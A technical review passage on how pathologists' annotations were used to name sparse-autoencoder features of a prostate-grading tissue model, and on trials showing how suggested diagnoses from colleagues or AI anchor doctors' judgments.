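The pathologists in the PICASSO study looked at features and then named them. Zafeiriou and colleagues instead started with names that pathologists had already applied to prostate tissue and trained features to match them. The annotations record each pathologist's choices separately, so researchers can trace disagreements from the tissue to the feature names and then to the model's grades.

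### What the pathologists marked

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, using Gleason patterns 3 to 5 (patterns 1 and 2 have fallen out of use). In pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4, they are fused, poorly formed or cribriform. In pattern 5, there are hardly any glands, and the cancer grows as single cells, cords or solid groups, sometimes with dead tissue in the middle (comedonecrosis). The Gleason score of a tissue sample is the sum of its most common pattern and its highest one, and higher scores mean more aggressive cancers.

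Browning and colleagues cite kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 for agreement on Gleason scores among general pathologists, and 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists. Even leading experts disagree on some cases. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues, 2020), 23 of them failed to reach a two-thirds majority on 36 of 87 biopsies chosen for their difficulty.

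A grade doesn't record which shapes the pathologist saw. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, collected that information for 1,015 small round tissue samples, called cores. The dataset and the model trained on it are both called GleasonXAI. The 54 participating pathologists came from ten countries and had a median of 15 years' experience. One drafted a vocabulary, and a panel of nine participants revised it. Six outlined the Gleason patterns on cores that had no outlines yet, and 47 described the tissue inside the outlines. The final data include descriptions from 42 of these 47, with three independent readers for each core.

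The readers chose from a list of detailed descriptions, called sub-explanations. The researchers grouped these into nine broader explanations, such as "cribriform glands", each of which belongs to one Gleason pattern.

Agreement fell as the categories became finer. Across groups of three readers, kappa ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 for whether a pattern was present in a core, and from below zero to about 0.86 for explanations and sub-explanations. All three readers agreed on the pattern for 61% of the tissue area, on the explanation for 45%, and on the sub-explanation for 30%. The area figures also depend on how carefully each reader drew the boundaries.

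The agreement on patterns is probably inflated, because the readers saw an existing grade and an outline of each pattern before they started. They could choose a description from a different pattern if they disagreed, but seeing the grade and outlines first may still have influenced them. The grade also narrowed the choice of explanation, since a reader who accepted that an area was pattern 4 had only three of the nine explanations left.

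The low agreement on sub-explanations may exaggerate how differently the readers saw the tissue. In the 2024 preprint of *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, 20 of the 29 sub-explanations in use had a kappa below 0.2. One of the lowest, at 0.02, was for well-formed, fairly uniform glands. Another option for pattern 3 was single, separate glands. Many glands fit both descriptions, so two readers could pick different ones without disagreeing about what they saw.

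### Soft labels and majority votes

Training a model requires a target for every pixel, including those where the readers disagreed. A majority vote assigns each pixel the class that most readers chose, while a soft label records the share of readers who chose each class.

| What the three readers marked | Majority-vote label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Cribriform, cribriform, poorly formed | Cribriform | 67% cribriform, 33% poorly formed |
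| Solid group, solid group, comedonecrosis | Solid group | 67% solid group, 33% comedonecrosis |
| Cribriform, poorly formed, benign | None | 33% each |

A majority vote excludes the pixel in the bottom row from training, as it did 14% of the tissue area in GleasonXAI when the classes were explanations. It also discards minority opinions, which matters most for rare classes. For comedonecrosis, single cells, compressed glands and glomeruloid glands (which contain a tuft of cells, like the filters in a kidney), 88% to 95% of the area that anyone marked was marked by only one reader.

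A common way to train on either kind of label is to minimize the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c$$

where *y<sub>c</sub>* is the label's share for class *c* and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the model gives it. *L* is lowest when the two match. For the pixel in the top row, a model trained on soft labels therefore does best by predicting cribriform with 67% probability, while a model trained on majority votes does best by predicting it with certainty.

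Mittmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training some models to find the explanations and others to find the patterns directly. For models trained on explanations, they added up the predicted probabilities of the explanations within each pattern. The table gives the macro Dice score, which measures how well the predicted areas of each pattern overlapped with the readers' majority. A score of 1 means perfect overlap, and every class has equal weight.

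| Trained to find | Training loss | Majority-vote labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.625 |
| Explanations | Dice | 0.610 | 0.711 |
| Patterns | Cross-entropy | 0.722 | 0.733 |
| Patterns | Dice | 0.694 | 0.688 |

The paper highlights the jump from 0.168 to 0.625, but the lower figure is suspicious. When the researchers scored explanations, the cross-entropy models trained on majority votes had an ordinary Dice score (which doesn't weight the classes equally) of 0.61. Merging explanations into patterns should have raised that score, because confusing two explanations of the same pattern no longer counts as an error, but it fell to 0.37. The merging step may have gone wrong, in which case the labels explain only part of the jump.

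The Dice-loss comparison, 0.610 against 0.711, is probably a better guide, though the majority-vote score varied a lot across its three training runs (standard deviation 0.11). Soft labels made almost no difference for models trained on patterns, where two or more readers agreed on 98% of the tissue area. Soft labels seem to help moderately when readers often disagree.

Soft labels are also noisy with only three readers. If half of all pathologists would mark a spot as cribriform, three randomly chosen readers will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the label will show no disagreement. A soft label also cannot show whether the minority was right.

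A minority opinion can also disappear when the model's output is displayed. GleasonXAI never ranked comedonecrosis as the most likely class, so a map of the most likely class at each point would leave it out, even though it is a sign of a worse outlook.

### Training features to match the votes

Zafeiriou and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activity of UNI2-h, a tissue-image model related to UNI, for 4,048 biopsy slides. On average, 48 features were active on each token, which covered a square of tissue about 0.03 millimeters wide.

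They then continued training on 812 of the GleasonXAI cores, with an added task. For each of the nine explanations, the features had to predict the share of the three readers who had marked it at that token, which could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The prediction for explanation *c* has roughly the form

$$\hat{v}_c = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_j g_{cj}\, w_{cj}\, f_j\Big)$$

where *f<sub>j</sub>* is the activity of feature *j*, *w<sub>cj</sub>* and *b<sub>c</sub>* are adjustable weights, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The gate *g<sub>cj</sub>* controls whether feature *j* can contribute to explanation *c* at all. Training minimized

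$$E_{\text{cores}} + E_{\text{biopsies}} + 4\,E_{\text{votes}} + 3\,G$$

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding UNI2-h's activity on the cores and on the original biopsies. *E*<sub>votes</sub> is the error in predicting the readers' votes, and *G* is the share of gates that are open. Including *G* keeps the number of features per explanation small. A feature received the name of an explanation if its gate for that explanation ended above 0.5.

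This stage also changed the encoder and decoder, so it adjusted the features to fit the votes better. This is very different from asking an expert what an existing feature means. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, used a similar method on the language model GPT-2, reserving one feature for each concept on a fixed list. They caution that the one-to-one match between features and concepts comes from the training and needn't reflect how the model organizes information. Likewise, the named features show that UNI2-h's activity contains enough information to predict what pathologists call cribriform, but not that UNI2-h has a separate "cribriform" feature of its own.

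Six explanations got usable names. The table shows the readers' kappa from the preprint beside Zafeiriou and colleagues' results. For each explanation, they summed the activity of its features into a map of the tissue and scored the map against tokens that at least two readers had marked. An area under the curve of 0.5 is chance level.

| Explanation | Readers' kappa | Named features | Area under the curve | Range over seven runs |
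|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 0.71 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919 to 0.924 |
| Solid groups | 0.55 | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938 to 0.946 |
| Cords | 0.53 | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947 to 0.950 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 0.53 | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759 to 0.763 |
| Cribriform glands | 0.43 | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898 to 0.900 |
| Comedonecrosis | 0.35 | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719 to 0.860 |
| Glomeruloid glands | 0.33 | – | – | – |
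| Single cells | 0.18 | – | – | – |
| Compressed glands | 0.15 | – | – | – |

The three unnamed explanations have the lowest kappas. Zafeiriou and colleagues left them out because two or more readers had marked each on at most 1,362 tokens, compared with at least 3,956 for every other explanation. Single cells and glomeruloid glands were rare. Compressed glands were not among the rarest explanations by number of cores, so disagreement probably had more to do with their exclusion. A concept can go unnamed because experts don't recognize it consistently, even when it is not among the rarest.

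Among the six that remained, kappa does not predict the map's accuracy well. Readers agreed less about cribriform glands than about poorly formed ones, yet the cribriform map is much more accurate. This may be partly because the score counts a token as positive only if two readers marked it, which excludes many disputed places.

The names describe sets of features better than they describe individual features. The six sets list 89 features in total, but only 69 are different, because some features have two or three names. To see which name fit each feature best, Zafeiriou and colleagues calculated how much more often readers had marked each explanation where the feature was active than elsewhere. The set's own name fit best for all 16 well-formed features and 14 of the 15 cord features, but for only 3 of the 12 solid-group features and 1 of the 5 comedonecrosis features. Most features in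 those last two sets are also in the cord set, because the readers often marked these structures in the same places. An auditor who looked up a single "comedonecrosis" feature would probably find one that tracks cords better than comedonecrosis.

Pairs of images that differ in only one respect can help separate concepts that occur together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made such pairs artificially to check matches between features and human annotations. Two tissue images that differed only in comedonecrosis would show directly whether a feature responds to it, although realistic pairs would be harder to make for tissue.

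### New hospitals and repeated training

A feature set could predict the votes well just by fitting the habits of the readers it was trained on. To guard against this, Zafeiriou and colleagues scored each core with a version of the features trained only on cores from other groups of readers. They also tested two maps on other datasets without retraining.

The cribriform map was tested on small images from another hospital, where different experts had labeled cribriform glands. Its area under the curve was 0.849, about the same as the 0.822 of an ordinary network trained on the GleasonXAI annotations. It scored 0.789 on images that all contained pattern 4, where it had to separate cribriform glands from similar structures. The map's two scores are imprecise because the test images came from only 21 patients. The 95% interval for the 0.789 runs from 0.629 to 0.963.

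For pattern 5, Zafeiriou and colleagues combined the maps for cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis. On 101 new cores, the combined map scored between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists supplied the reference. This is good evidence that the features track something pathologists outside GleasonXAI also recognize. But the name "poorly formed glands", which had the second-lowest score on GleasonXAI, was not tested on either dataset. The missing test matters because the most common dispute in Egevad and colleagues' difficult cases was whether glands were poorly formed (pattern 4) or were pattern 3 glands cut at an angle.

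Another important check is to repeat the training, because an autoencoder's features can depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on a language model, using the same data but different random starts. In one large example, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other run. If names depended as heavily on chance, we would learn little about one autoencoder by auditing another.

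Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming stage four times with the same autoencoder and three times with newly trained ones. Accuracy changed by less than 0.01 for five maps, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis, which had the fewest features. The stability of the other five is reassuring but not surprising, since every run trained the features to predict the same votes. Two maps with the same accuracy can still differ in particular places, and the researchers don't report how closely the maps from different runs matched.

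### Removing the named features

The named features would be of little use for auditing if the grade didn't depend on them. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained a separate network to grade tissue from all 2,048 features, named and unnamed. They then set the named features for one pattern to zero and counted how many tokens the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and with features that activated about as often.

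| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in tokens assigned to the pattern | Change after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

These figures are for 100 test slides. On all 506, removing the named features cut the three patterns by 97.6%, 48.7% and 89.9%, but the researchers didn't run the random removals on this full set.

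The effects are far outside the random range, so the grading network clearly relies on these features. But the comparison probably exaggerates how special they are. The 69 named features are 3.4% of the total but account for a median of 42% of all feature activity on tumor tissue, compared with 12% on other tissue. Random features that are active just as often may be weaker or active mainly on healthy tissue, where removing them would hardly affect the cancer grade. Unnamed features with equally strong activity on tumors would have been a stricter control.

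However, general damage to the network's input can't explain all of the results. Removing the features for well-formed glands nearly eliminated pattern 3 but increased pattern 4 by 52% and pattern 5 by 19%. General damage would more likely have reduced all three patterns. Apparently, without evidence of well-formed glands, the network graded much of the same tissue as more aggressive.

As in Yeo and colleagues' study, ablation tests whether the features matter but not whether their names are right. Removing the five comedonecrosis features cut pattern 5 by 65%, more likely because most of them also respond to cords than because the network relies heavily on comedonecrosis, which is rare. Removing the cord set alone cut pattern 5 by 69%. Support for the names comes from the readers' annotations, and it is weak for comedonecrosis.

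Changing a model's output successfully doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts either. One of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 at changing one fact in a language model's answers while leaving others alone, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. Zafeiriou and colleagues could run a similar check by aligning a partly random autoencoder with the same votes and repeating the removals.

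The grading network was also built to use these features, so an auditor couldn't assume that an existing grading model that works directly from UNI2-h's activity depends on them in the same way. Using the features doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. On biopsies from the training hospital, a network that used UNI2-h's activity directly outlined the patterns slightly better (a Dice score of 0.742 against 0.728), but the feature-based network did better on patterns 4 and 5 at another hospital.

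### What stays unnamed

About half of the pattern 4 assignments remained after all 34 named features for that pattern were removed, so the network must also have been using some of the 1,979 unnamed features. Some of these may respond to glomeruloid glands, which belong to pattern 4 but have no named features of their own. They could also respond to a useful sign for which pathologists have no word, or to something unrelated to the disease.

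Like the tissue folds in the PICASSO study, differences in how laboratories prepare and scan tissue can affect a model. Zafeiriou and colleagues report that *EXPOSE* (2026) found sparse features associated with such differences. When the same biopsies went through a different brand of scanner, kappa between Zafeiriou and colleagues' own system and one pathologist fell from about 0.80 to 0.66. The named features' share of activity on tumor tissue also fell, from 38% to 31%, so they are less informative about the grade on those scans. The researchers think the problem arises in UNI2-h's activity, before the autoencoder.

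GleasonXAI calculates the pattern entirely from the nine explanations, so no unnamed evidence enters at the last step, and this didn't reduce its accuracy on patterns. But the network that produces the explanations is still opaque, and could use scanner marks to decide that a gland is cribriform. Zafeiriou and colleagues deliberately kept the unnamed features so that the grading network wouldn't lose evidence that the annotations don't cover. Keeping them also makes it possible to measure how much of the grade the named features account for, which an auditor should want to know.

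More readers would make the vote shares less noisy, and more annotated tissue might make it possible to name the three missing explanations, but neither would remove a bias that the readers share. Suppose seeing "pattern 4" on the screen led all three readers to mark some borderline glands as poorly formed, when only one would have otherwise. The vote share would be 1 instead of 1/3, and training would treat the label as unanimous. The resulting features would also score well against other GleasonXAI readers, because they saw grades too. New readers could describe a few hundred of the same cores without seeing any grade or outline, which would help estimate how much of the agreement came from what the original readers saw on the screen.

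## How a suggested answer changes an expert's judgment

The GleasonXAI readers saw a grade before they described the tissue, and the intensive-care doctors were given a machine-written name to score. Many studies of feature labels show experts a suggestion first, because checking one is quicker than writing a label. But if seeing a suggestion makes experts more likely to agree with it, their approval is weaker evidence that the label is right.

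No experiment seems to have measured how strongly a suggestion sways feature labelers by randomly choosing which of them see one. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose experts could consult clusters of similar machine-written explanations and all came to rely on them. For clear features, the clusters alone were enough for a confident judgment. For ambiguous features, they led experts away from their first ideas. The only sign of harm is that one expert reversed three labels after reading the explanations first, and without a ground truth nobody can tell how many other labels the clusters improved.

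Researchers have run proper experiments in medicine on how a suggested answer changes a doctor's judgment. Psychologists call the pull of an answer seen beforehand "anchoring" and the tendency to follow a computer's answer "automation bias". *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that even a random number can act as an anchor. A colleague's diagnosis is more informative than a random number, so a doctor who moves toward it may be responding sensibly to evidence. But even then, the doctor's answer becomes less useful as a check on that diagnosis.

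### Second opinions on skin biopsies

The best evidence is a randomized trial by the group that had measured how often pathologists disagree about skin biopsies. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) gave each of 149 dermatopathologists (specialists in skin tissue) a set of 18 biopsies from a pool of 90. At least a year later, they read the same slides again. They did not know the slides were the same, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*.

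At the second reading, the dermatopathologists saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of the cases. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The diagnoses were real, but the researchers always picked one more or less severe than the reader's own first diagnosis, choosing the direction at random.

The comparison cases matter because pathologists often change their minds without prompting. The table shows how many times more likely they were to move toward a diagnosis when they saw it than when they saw none. The breakdown by accuracy comes from The Hospitalist (2022), a medical newspaper.

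| | Moving up after a more severe diagnosis | Moving down after a less severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.52 (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73) | 1.38 (1.19 to 1.59) |
| First reading had been correct | 1.96 (1.31 to 2.93) | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.64) |
| First reading had been wrong | 1.46 (1.27 to 1.68) | 1.32 (1.07 to 1.64) |

The absolute effect is probably smaller than these ratios suggest. In the group's earlier study, a third of repeat readings changed class. If half of those changes were upward, about one reading in six moves up without prompting, and a ratio of 1.52 raises this to about one in four. Seeing the more severe diagnosis would then have moved about 9 readings in 100, and most readers would have kept their original diagnosis.

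Readers who were right the first time were still swayed. Their ratio of 1.96 may be larger because they were less likely to move up on their own, so that the same number of extra moves gives a larger ratio, rather than because they were easier to sway. Elmore suggested that the pull upward was stronger because doctors worry about missing a cancer. The difference between 1.52 and 1.38 is small enough to be chance.

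The Hospitalist reports that the earlier diagnosis influenced readers regardless of their years of experience or how often they gave second opinions. Before the trial, 31% of the readers had said that they don't take earlier reports into account. Less severe earlier diagnoses lowered the severity of their own diagnoses about as much as they did for other readers. More severe ones raised it somewhat less (1.29 against 1.64), but the difference was not statistically significant. An expert's assurance that a suggested label had no influence is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

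The trial measured how much a suggested diagnosis swayed readers, not its overall effect on accuracy. Every diagnosis the readers saw contradicted their first answer, whereas in ordinary practice many first reports would agree with the second reader. Some of the changes readers made must also have been corrections. Kathleen Kerr, the senior author, speculated that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. Many model features are probably at least as hard to label.

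### Suggestions from a computer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

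| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy came from wrong suggestions lowering it and how much from right ones raising it. If they would have got 60% right on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

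In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The criticism is fair for mammography, but 30% may be too low for feature labels, since 46% of the MAIRA-2 labels scored below the level that Bouzid and colleagues treat as chance.

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, and it helped even more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%.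 For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the unchanged rate among the most experienced readers could easily be due to chance.

Experience may protect experts from wrong suggestions when it lets them recognize the right answer with confidence, which would reconcile these results with the skin trial. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of harmless vessel variations can overrule a computer that marks one as an aneurysm, but even specialists are unsure about many skin biopsies. If so, a long medical career may do little to protect doctors when they label features, because few of them have practiced it.

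A computer can also mislead experts by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers chose many cases where the tool was wrong. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with it. Their eyes also fixated slightly less often on these images, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

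Wrong marks did less harm. On 14 normal mammograms where the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. (The readers always worked alone first, so practice could also explain some of the change.)

Labels can also be incomplete. For example, the intensive-care label "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" left out insulin. If doctors behave like these mammogram readers, the omission would make them less likely to ask why the feature included insulin.

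### Evidence beside the suggestion

Researchers usually show experts a label with the examples it was based on, which should help them catch a bad label. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a similar safeguard in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician first judged two cases alone, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with those from a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw image-based explanations of what the model was relying on.

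On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models responding to irrelevant things such as low bone density, which should have made the bias easy to spot. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations did only 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have done nothing, or they may have undone more than half of the damage.

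The biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the ordinary ones did good. If a share *b* of the predictions came from the biased model, the clinicians would break even when

$$2.9(1-b) - 11.3\,b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{2.9}{14.2} \approx 0.20$$

Without explanations, the predictions would help overall only if fewer than about one in five came from the biased model, and with explanations, fewer than about one in three. These thresholds won't transfer exactly to feature labels, partly because the ordinary model made some mistakes and the biased one was sometimes right. But they suggest that showing experts a set of proposed labels improves their answers only if the set is fairly accurate.

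A suggestion can also change which evidence an expert looks for. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. A blood clot in the lungs can cause the same symptom. In 4.1% of the visits, a nurse had mentioned heart failure when writing down the reason for the visit, before the doctor arrived. Doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for a clot, compared with 13.4% of the others, and those they did test waited about 15 minutes longer for the test. Doctors also ordered the usual blood test for heart failure more often for these patients (78% against 71%).

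These figures are adjusted for differences between patients and compare visits to the same doctor. Clots turned up about equally often in the two groups over the next 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%), so a mention of heart failure doesn't seem to have been a useful clue that a clot was unlikely. But this was not an experiment. Some patients may have blamed their heart failure when talking to both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctors may have been reacting to the patients rather than the note. The smaller group also had only about 4,400 visits, too few to rule out a modest difference in how common clots were.

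The same thing could happen when a doctor reads the label "Mechanical Ventilation with Respiratory Failure" before opening ten patient records. The doctor may check the ventilator settings, see that they match the label, and not read the rest of the records.

### Better readings or a shared anchor?

Studies of AI assistance often report that it makes experts agree more. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), 14 pathologists, three of them in training, graded biopsies alone and, at least three months later, with an AI system. The system outlined cancerous glands in a different color for each Gleason pattern and gave an overall grade. On the 100 biopsies they graded both times, the pathologists' median weighted kappa with a reference standard rose from 0.799 to 0.872. Their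 agreement with one another rose more, from 0.737 to 0.859.

The AI may have helped the pathologists read the tissue better, for instance by drawing attention to glands they had overlooked. Or they may have looked no more carefully than before and just moved their grades toward the AI's. That would make them agree more with one another and with the reference, because the AI's own kappa with the reference was 0.854, higher than that of 10 of the 14 pathologists.

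A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Treat the kappas as correlations. If the pathologists' errors are independent, and a typical pathologist's grade has correlation *a* with the true grade and the reference has correlation *g*, then

$$\text{agreement between pathologists} = a^2, \qquad \text{agreement with the reference} = a\,g$$

The unassisted results imply *a* = 0.86 and *g* = 0.93. To match the assisted agreement between pathologists, *a* has to rise to 0.93.

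For the other explanation, suppose each pathologist's assisted grade was 70% their own first grade and 30% the AI's. The calculation also needs an assumed correlation between the pathologists' own grades and the AI's, and 0.78 is about what independent errors would give.

| | Reported without AI | Reported with AI | Predicted if every pathologist read better | Predicted if every pathologist moved 30% toward the AI |
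|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pathologists | 0.737 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| Agreement with the reference | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.863 | 0.856 |

Both predictions are within 0.02 of the reported figures, so we can't tell which explanation is right from a rise in agreement, even agreement with a good reference. Both explanations may well be partly right.

The study's other results are also ambiguous. Nine of the ten pathologists who had scored below the AI improved, and none of the four who had scored above it did. This could have happened because they all moved toward the AI's grades, or because the AI corrected mistakes that only the weaker graders were making. On 87 biopsies graded by a separate international panel, 12 of the pathologists scored 0.733 alone and 0.786 with the AI, and the AI scored 0.748 by itself. The pathologists added something to the AI's grades, but they may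 have done so just by averaging those grades with their own, since the average of two imperfect graders who make different mistakes is usually better than either.

For a patient, it may not matter which explanation is right, because the grade is closer to the experts' consensus either way. But it matters a lot when experts are supposed to check a machine, because pathologists who move 30% of the way toward every suggestion will also move toward the wrong ones.

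To test whether a suggestion only helps experts see better or acts as an anchor, researchers can compare assisted and unassisted readings of cases where the suggestion is wrong. Accuracy on these cases should hold up if the suggestion only helps experts see better, but experts will converge on the wrong answer if it anchors them. Researchers should randomize who gets a suggestion or which reading comes first, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. They could also give different experts different suggestions for the same case, since a strong anchor would then make the experts disagree more.

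None of the experiments that used computer suggestions on images has all of these elements. Dratsch and colleagues included wrong suggestions but no unassisted readings. Bulten and colleagues included unassisted readings but always collected them first, and they didn't separately report the cases where the AI was wrong. The eye-tracking study included both wrong suggestions and unassisted readings, but in a fixed order. The skin trial comes closest, although its suggestions came from pathologists.

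The unassisted readings are also needed to tell which errors the suggestion caused. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees would have given the same wrong answer without the suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) includes an unassisted condition, so readers can estimate how many errors of this kind would have happened anyway.

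### The case for showing suggestions

Suggestions can make experts more accurate overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two people, with 44% fewer readings. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial counted cancers, so these results can't be an artifact of experts agreeing with one another.

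Suggestions can also correct errors that experts share. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), physicians answered a question about what to do for a patient's symptoms, before and after getting help from AI. Before the help, only 12% chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most (62%) chose the same wrong answer, an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Many of the gains in accuracy after AI help came from this question.

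Saving time is an even stronger reason to suggest labels when experts are labeling features. A pathologist who spent one minute approving or rejecting a label for each of the 49,152 Histoscope features would need about 20 weeks of full-time work, and writing the labels from scratch would take far longer.

But the benefits seem to depend on the task. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when experts can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, feature labels are hard to check, because a doctor can't tell whether a label is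 too broad without working out what else it would cover.

### Ways to reduce the pull

The simplest remedy is to have experts record their own answer before they see the suggestion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists classified mammograms, reassessed them with AI, and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a classification, the reasons were split fairly evenly among having overlooked something that the AI flagged, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Confidence ratings collected after a suggestion may therefore reflect the suggestion more than the evidence.

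When experts answer before seeing a suggestion, their first answers are independent of it. Researchers can use those answers to measure agreement and to see how far each expert moved after seeing the suggestion. The final answers may still be just as anchored, and none of these studies compared experts who had committed to an answer first with experts who hadn't. Showing the suggestion afterward also gives experts any useful information in it. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that a first report sometimes contains critical information that a second reader needs. Elmore advised reading the slides without the report "at least initially".

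Having experts label every feature before they see a suggested answer loses much of the time that suggestions save. It would be faster to collect independent first labels for only a random sample of features and use them to estimate how much the suggestions influence the labels for the rest.

Hiding the fact that a machine wrote the label probably won't do much to reduce its influence, because experts would still see an answer before forming their own. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

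Warning experts about the problem may not be enough either. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Because all of the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposed showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment didn't test any of these measures.

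Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors a patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. The equivalent for a feature would be showing its main variables and examples without a name. A doctor who sees "low blood pressure, high lactate, rising drug doses" instead of "Cardiogenic Shock" still has to decide whether the evidence points to the heart.

Offering several candidates might also reduce the influence of any one of them, but there is little evidence for this. The trial reported in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* gave 11 physicians a list of ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 cases, while another 11 worked without a list. The list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. The trial compared ten candidates with none, so it can't show whether a list of ten anchors physicians less than a single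 suggestion would. A list of feature labels has a separate advantage if the other candidates are labels of closely related features, because the expert has to find a reason to prefer one, and researchers can count how often the expert chooses the label that best predicts the feature's activity.

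## What panels, second opinions and vote-combining achieve

Experts who label features independently will often disagree, but people who use the labels usually want one answer per feature. Doctors have faced this problem for decades, and they settle disagreements by voting, discussing the case, asking another colleague, or calculating which rater to trust. Some of these methods take far more work than others. They remove much of the noise in expert judgments but do much less to correct errors that the experts share.

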